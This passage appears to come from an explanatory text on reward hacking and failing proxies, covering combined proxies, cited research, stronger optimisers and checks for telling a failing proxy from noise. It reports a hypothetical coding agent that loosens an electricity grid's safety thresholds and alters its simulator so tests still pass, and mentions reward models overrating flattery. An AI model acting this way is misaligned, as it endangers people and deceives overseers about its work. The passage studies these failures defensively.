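The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A team without real outcomes couldn't do that. The theory suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some real outcomes. All these penalties depend on the ordinary behaviour being acceptable, and they hold back good new behaviour as well as bad.

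### Several proxies at once

Combining proxies helps if their errors differ. Averaging four proxies that each have a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome raises the correlation to 0.89 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it rises only to 0.78, and if all four have the same errors, it doesn't rise at all. Four reward models trained on the same raters' judgements will probably all score flattery too highly, as the raters did.

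Combining signals of different kinds therefore helps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained systems to play Atari games and drive on a simulated motorway, using both a flawed reward and a person who sometimes corrected the systems' actions. The person could correct bad behaviour learned from the reward, and the reward limited the damage when the person was wrong. The researchers report better results with both signals than with either alone.

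*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the work of Laidlaw and colleagues by training against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This protects against more kinds of error than training against one fixed proxy, but only those represented in the set.

When people change their behaviour in response to a metric, Manheim suggests using several metrics, choosing among them at random, or keeping them secret. For example, video makers can't pad their videos to suit a metric they don't know about. But they may think the system is unfair, which is a problem if the platform depends on their trust.

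### When the optimiser gets stronger

A proxy that passes every check with one model may fail with a more capable one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. A weak agent can do little harm. But most outages are protective shutdowns, and a very capable agent could prevent these by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

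They prove that, under their assumptions, a capable enough optimiser will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that, however little information people can supply, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation does better than not optimising at all. They call this result Goldilocks' law.

The theorem does not show how to find the right proxy or the right level. The first result also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about other outcomes from the value of one, or at best only about a fixed group of similar ones. This assumption is too pessimistic for most applications. A team that switches to a stronger model or a larger search should still retest its proxy, even if the proxy has not changed.

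### Telling a failing proxy from noise

A gap between the proxy and the outcome doesn't prove that the proxy is failing, because luck alone inflates the score of the top-scoring candidate. A fall in the outcome is better evidence, but a single low reading may also be chance. If nothing has changed, four checks in a row will come out in steadily falling order about 4% of the time. The team should rule out faults in the live system's inputs before attributing a fall to noise or the proxy.

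| Check | Points to noise | Points to a failing proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison with new users or a new random seed | The disagreement disappears | It comes back at a similar size |
| Compare the change in the outcome with the differences between identical versions | It is within their usual range | It is well outside it |
| Look at the outcome over several checks | It goes up and down | It keeps falling while the proxy rises |
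| Compare light and heavy optimisation | The outcome is level or still rising | The outcome is worse under heavy optimisation |
| Sort the disagreements by type of change and group of users | They are scattered | They cluster, for example in changes that prompt people to watch |
| Read the outputs with the highest proxy scores | They look like other good outputs | They share an odd feature, such as extra length or a missing answer |
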